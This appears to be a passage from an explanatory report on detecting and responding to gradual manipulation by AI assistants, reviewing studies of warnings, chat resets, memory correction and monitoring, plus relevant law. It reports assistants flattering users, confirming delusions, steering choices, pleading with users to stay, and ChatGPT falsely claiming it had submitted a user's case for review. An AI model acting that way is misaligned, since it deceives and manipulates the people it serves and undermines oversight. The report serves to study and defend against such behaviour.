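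Letting users correct their own entries is the simplest safeguard, and in Claude a correction applies to every later conversation. This works well for an old address but less well for a belief the user still holds. The florist could open her settings, read that her accountant recommends changes to earn fees, and find nothing wrong. She would have more to think about if the entry read, "On 3 March, user guessed that her accountant wanted a fee for setting up a company. Assistant said there might be tax reasons, but nobody checked."

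## What to do when a pattern is detected

If a user asks for help making a nerve agent, the application can block the reply, because the harm is in that one reply. Now suppose a detector flags the bakery conversation at the assistant's sixth reply. That reply is mostly a resignation letter, which the woman asked for and is entitled to send. Blocking it would leave her without a letter and wouldn't undo the five replies she has already read.

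Ending the conversation could be worse. After two months, the assistant may be the only adviser who knows her whole plan, and she would lose it the week she resigns. The two-week experiment with ChatGPT users is weak evidence of what happens when someone who relies on an assistant for support loses it without warning, because its participants volunteered and knew when they would regain access.

### Matching the response to the evidence

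A provider can respond more or less forcefully, and a forceful response does more damage when the detector is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a correct flag and *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting makes sense when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If only 12% of flags are right, as in the earlier calculation for whole user histories, the benefit of acting on a correct flag has to be more than seven times the harm of acting on a wrong one (0.88 / 0.12 ≈ 7.3). Asking the woman what her sister thinks of the lease probably meets that standard, but having a stranger read two months of family quarrels probably doesn't.

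The table suggests what each response should require. These are judgements, and the order is only rough.

| Response | Evidence it should require | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Change the next reply | A weak signal, such as a rising score | A slightly unhelpful reply |
| Mention other advisers | Several replies that discourage consulting them | Irritation, or worse if the adviser is abusive |
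| Suggest a break or a new chat | A clearly better answer when the model doesn't receive the history | Lost context, and perhaps a sense of rejection |
| Show the user the pattern | Specific replies that the user can check | Needless distrust |
| Correct the memory | An entry that differs from the original conversation | A lost detail |
| Send to human review | A strong pattern and signs of serious harm, or the user's request | A stranger reads private messages |
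| Restrict the service | A reviewer's confirmation, after milder responses have failed | The user loses help they depend on |

### Changing the next reply

The assistant could write the resignation letter and add, "Your sister suggested a year of weekend markets first. Do you want to compare the two plans before you hand this in?" This brings back the advice that dropped out of the conversation and leaves the decision to her.

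*Lost in Delusion* tested several additions to the usual process for getting a model to change course. The tests used four open models and simulated users who became distressed, with or without delusions. The researchers left out Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, which already did well. In some versions, before replying, the model assessed the user's distress or delusions, wrote itself guidance on how to reply, or did both.

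When the user had no delusions, assessing distress cut the odds that a model would enable harm to 0.36 times the usual level. When the user was delusional, this ratio was 2.69 times as large, or about 0.97, so there was almost no benefit. The only method that significantly reduced how far models confirmed delusions was assessing delusions and then writing guidance. Having the model summarise the conversation first made it less likely to direct the user to outside help.

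A provider therefore probably needs to tell the model both what is wrong and what to do about it. It also needs a good enough detector, and these models were unreliable at detection. One missed 80% of delusional turns, and another wrongly flagged 62% of turns in which the user was only distressed. The simulated users also reacted to the changed replies, so the results reflect both the effect of each method and the different conversations it led to.

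In the same study, longer runs of replies that accepted a delusional user's premises were associated with fewer suggestions of outside help (a correlation of −0.44). For users without delusions, the correlation was slightly positive. This suggests that the assistant could stay warm towards the woman while no longer treating her sister's discouragement as a settled fact. Restricting the assistant to true statements would not be enough, because Chandra and colleagues' flattering chatbot could mislead users by choosing which true facts to mention.

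General reminders about the value of other people may not help much either. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, the text group received them regularly and still ended up more dependent than the voice groups. Reminding the user of what the sister suggested seems more promising, though nobody has compared the two. If the sister is a bully, the assistant should suggest someone else who knows about small shops.

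### A break or a new chat

When the woman returns to the same conversation after a break, the application sends the model the same history. A new chat starts without that history.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested how much this matters. In scripted conversations, a user insisted more and more strongly on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. For each wrong answer *w*, Shnaidman calculated

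Δ = *p*_after(*w*) − *p*_clean(*w*)

where *p*_clean is the probability the model gives *w* with no earlier conversation, and *p*_after is the probability after the attempted repair. A model that has fully recovered has a Δ of about zero. After a request to ignore the earlier pressure, Mistral-7B still had an average Δ of 0.66 on the harder set of questions.

Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of questions, which gives 14 combinations. The table shows how many returned to normal under a strict standard.

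| Repair | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| Retraction, stronger instruction or self-check, with the history kept | 2 or 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary in place of the history | 11 of 14 |
| History deleted | 14 of 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, because deleting the history nearly recreates the test without pressure. The models were also small and old, and the questions had known answers. Still, the results favour starting a new chat over typing "ignore what I said earlier". Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to continue doing so, which is another reason to start a new chat.

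Reliable evidence can help even if the conversation history is kept. When Shnaidman added trusted evidence about the right answer, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. But this evidence came from the test's answer key, and personal decisions, such as whether to open a bakery, don't have one.

Starting a new chat doesn't change what the woman believes, and she may open it with "My sister always discourages me." If the assistant suggests a new chat, it could offer to start with her original question, whether a year of markets is worth the wait.

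The main reasons to use break reminders are that they are easy to add and might give her time to ring her sister. The two-week experiment didn't test reminders, because its participants gave up AI altogether.

### Warnings during a conversation

A provider can also show users what the detector found. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings change what people do. They asked 150 people in the United States to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. They instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants at ten points, for example by flattering them before making a suggestion, or by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

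The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. A separate model checked each exchange for manipulation. In two of the groups, when the model detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and the user saw a short prompt to reconsider. Participants in every group could flag messages they found manipulative.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged manipulative messages |
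|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering. In that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who had no help. The two kinds of live warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply makes a warning less effective.

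People who saw the dismissable warning resisted more, but they didn't flag significantly more messages or report more manipulation afterwards. The flagging result isn't very surprising, since someone who has just seen a warning has little reason to add a flag. Recognizing a tactic also didn't guarantee that people would resist it. Across all groups, participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other tactic, yet followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them.

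The warnings were often wrong. In the dismissable group, the average person received about nine warnings on turns the researchers had scripted as manipulative and four on turns scripted as neutral. The main result covers only decisions where the chatbot was steering people, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also discouraged people from taking good suggestions. The choices also had no real consequences, since nobody had to pay for the hotel.

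### Explaining the manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested more detailed warnings on 488 people, who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For instance, someone who asked about managing money might get a chatbot that pushed high-risk decisions. Each person sent seven to ten messages.

After the third reply, a randomly chosen half of the users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. These users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve. A summary showed what share of the replies were manipulative.

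People without the warnings moved an average of 15.30 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.30 points for people who had them. Confidence in their final beliefs rose by about the same amount in both groups.

This is a large effect, but the conditions were nearly ideal for a warning. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which a detector would not have in real conversations. The study also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the first notice. And someone who has just learned that a chatbot is manipulative may not want to admit that it changed their mind.

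The warnings affected people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions more than their plans to follow its advice. Trust was 3.51 out of 7 with the warnings and 5.02 without. People who had seen the warnings showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in under 5%. Those who resisted less also moved further towards the chatbot's aim, although people who already agreed with that aim would have had less reason to resist.

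The researchers worry that warnings could create a "protective honeypot" by making people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they should leave. They recommend giving users a clear way to leave and measuring whether they use it.

### Warnings in everyday use

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied warnings in people's own conversations. They gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension that used another language model to check every reply. The extension hid its findings for a week, then displayed them for a week.

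Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that it had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. After a flagged reply, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot in 10.8% of their next messages when they could see the flag and 8.7% when it was hidden. The difference was not significant.

The extension flagged about 44% of replies, and that many warnings would be hard to take seriously. The warnings most relevant to cumulative manipulation were among those participants valued least. Participants rated 58% of the warnings about flattery and 42% of those about human-like claims as helpful, compared with 80% of those about health or legal advice.

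Users may also rely on warnings instead of checking replies in other ways. Participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, but the study had no control group, so they may have been asking about different things. One participant felt more comfortable trusting replies without a flag. That would be a mistake with a slow pattern, which the extension could miss because the model that checked the messages received at most 12 recent ones.

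A useful warning to the woman with the bakery plan would cover the full two months and contain something she could check. It might read, "Five of the last six replies gave you a reason to consult your sister less. None discussed her suggestion about weekend markets." If she answers that she has already considered the markets and decided against them, the assistant should accept that.

### Correcting the memory, human review and restrictions

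If the assistant's memory contains "Sister discourages her", even a new chat will start from that view. The provider can compare the entry with the original conversation and replace it with "Sister suggested a year of weekend markets first." The provider should tell the woman about the change, because secretly editing the assistant's memory of her family would be another hidden influence.

The detector should identify the replies that caused concern so that a human reviewer can start with those. Unless someone is in immediate danger, the provider could ask the user's permission before the review. A user who asks for a review should get one whatever the detector's score. Allan Brooks asked for one and got only ChatGPT's false assurance that it had submitted his case.

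Restricting the user's account often penalises the wrong party, because the assistant is the source of the influence. If the provider finds the same pattern in many conversations, it should restrict the assistant, perhaps by withdrawing a version of the model or stopping a companion from pleading with users to stay. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also suggests transferring the conversation to an agent without the same incentive. If the provider must still limit one person's use, it should give them notice, let them save their conversations, and offer a human contact and a way to appeal.

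### What the law requires

The law requires very little of this. WUWM (2026) reports that New York and California are asking companies to remind users that chatbots are not real. Under California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, as enacted in 2025, an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours during continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. For other users, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services.

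The reminders depend on time, not on what the chatbot has been doing. A teenager who spent twenty minutes every night for a year discussing why her friends don't understand her might never see one.

In an opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that reminding people a chatbot is not human may do little for those who knowingly chose one, and could increase distress in people who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee describes the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Their argument doesn't settle whether reminders to take a break work.

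The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing cumulative manipulation. But its ban applies only if a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The woman's loss of her savings might count as significant harm, but someone would still have to show that she would have decided differently without the assistant.

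The ban doesn't specify how a provider should respond to a warning sign in one user's history. However, a provider that repeatedly detected the same pattern and did nothing would probably find it harder to claim the European Commission's exemption for incidental behaviour, which depends on the provider taking suitable precautions.

### Who should run the detector

A company that benefits when people use its assistant more has a reason to overlook a pattern that keeps them talking. In Moore and colleagues' logs, for example, romantic messages and claims of sentience were associated with longer conversations. Elangovan and colleagues argue for independent oversight partly because developers want to increase engagement and revenue, which may conflict with users' welfare. But companies also have financial reasons to act on these patterns, since a heavy user on a fixed subscription costs more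 to serve and harm can lead to lawsuits.

An outside detector avoids the provider's conflict of interest but can give another party access to users' chats. By default, Safety Nudges sent ChatGPT conversations to a Claude model and Claude conversations to an OpenAI model, so a competitor processed the users' chats. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want detectors to run on the user's device, although their prototype used the researchers' server.

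They also warn that a detector could itself be used to manipulate people. Their dismissible warning changed people's decisions, but it didn't make people report more awareness of manipulation. People who trusted AI more were also somewhat more likely to follow the chatbot's steering, so a company that monitored many conversations could learn whom it could most easily influence. They therefore want independent audits of both the detector and the assistant.

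The provider has the full conversation history and the memory entries, and it can change the next reply, while a browser extension can only warn the user. It therefore makes sense for the provider to run the detector and for an outside auditor to test it on conversations the provider did not choose. The auditor should publish how often the detector misses a pattern or raises a false alarm, and check what the provider did after each kind of alert.

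The auditor should also check who can change the threshold for an alert. If the team responsible for increasing use can raise it whenever use falls, the provider could ignore most of the manipulation that even an accurate classifier detects.
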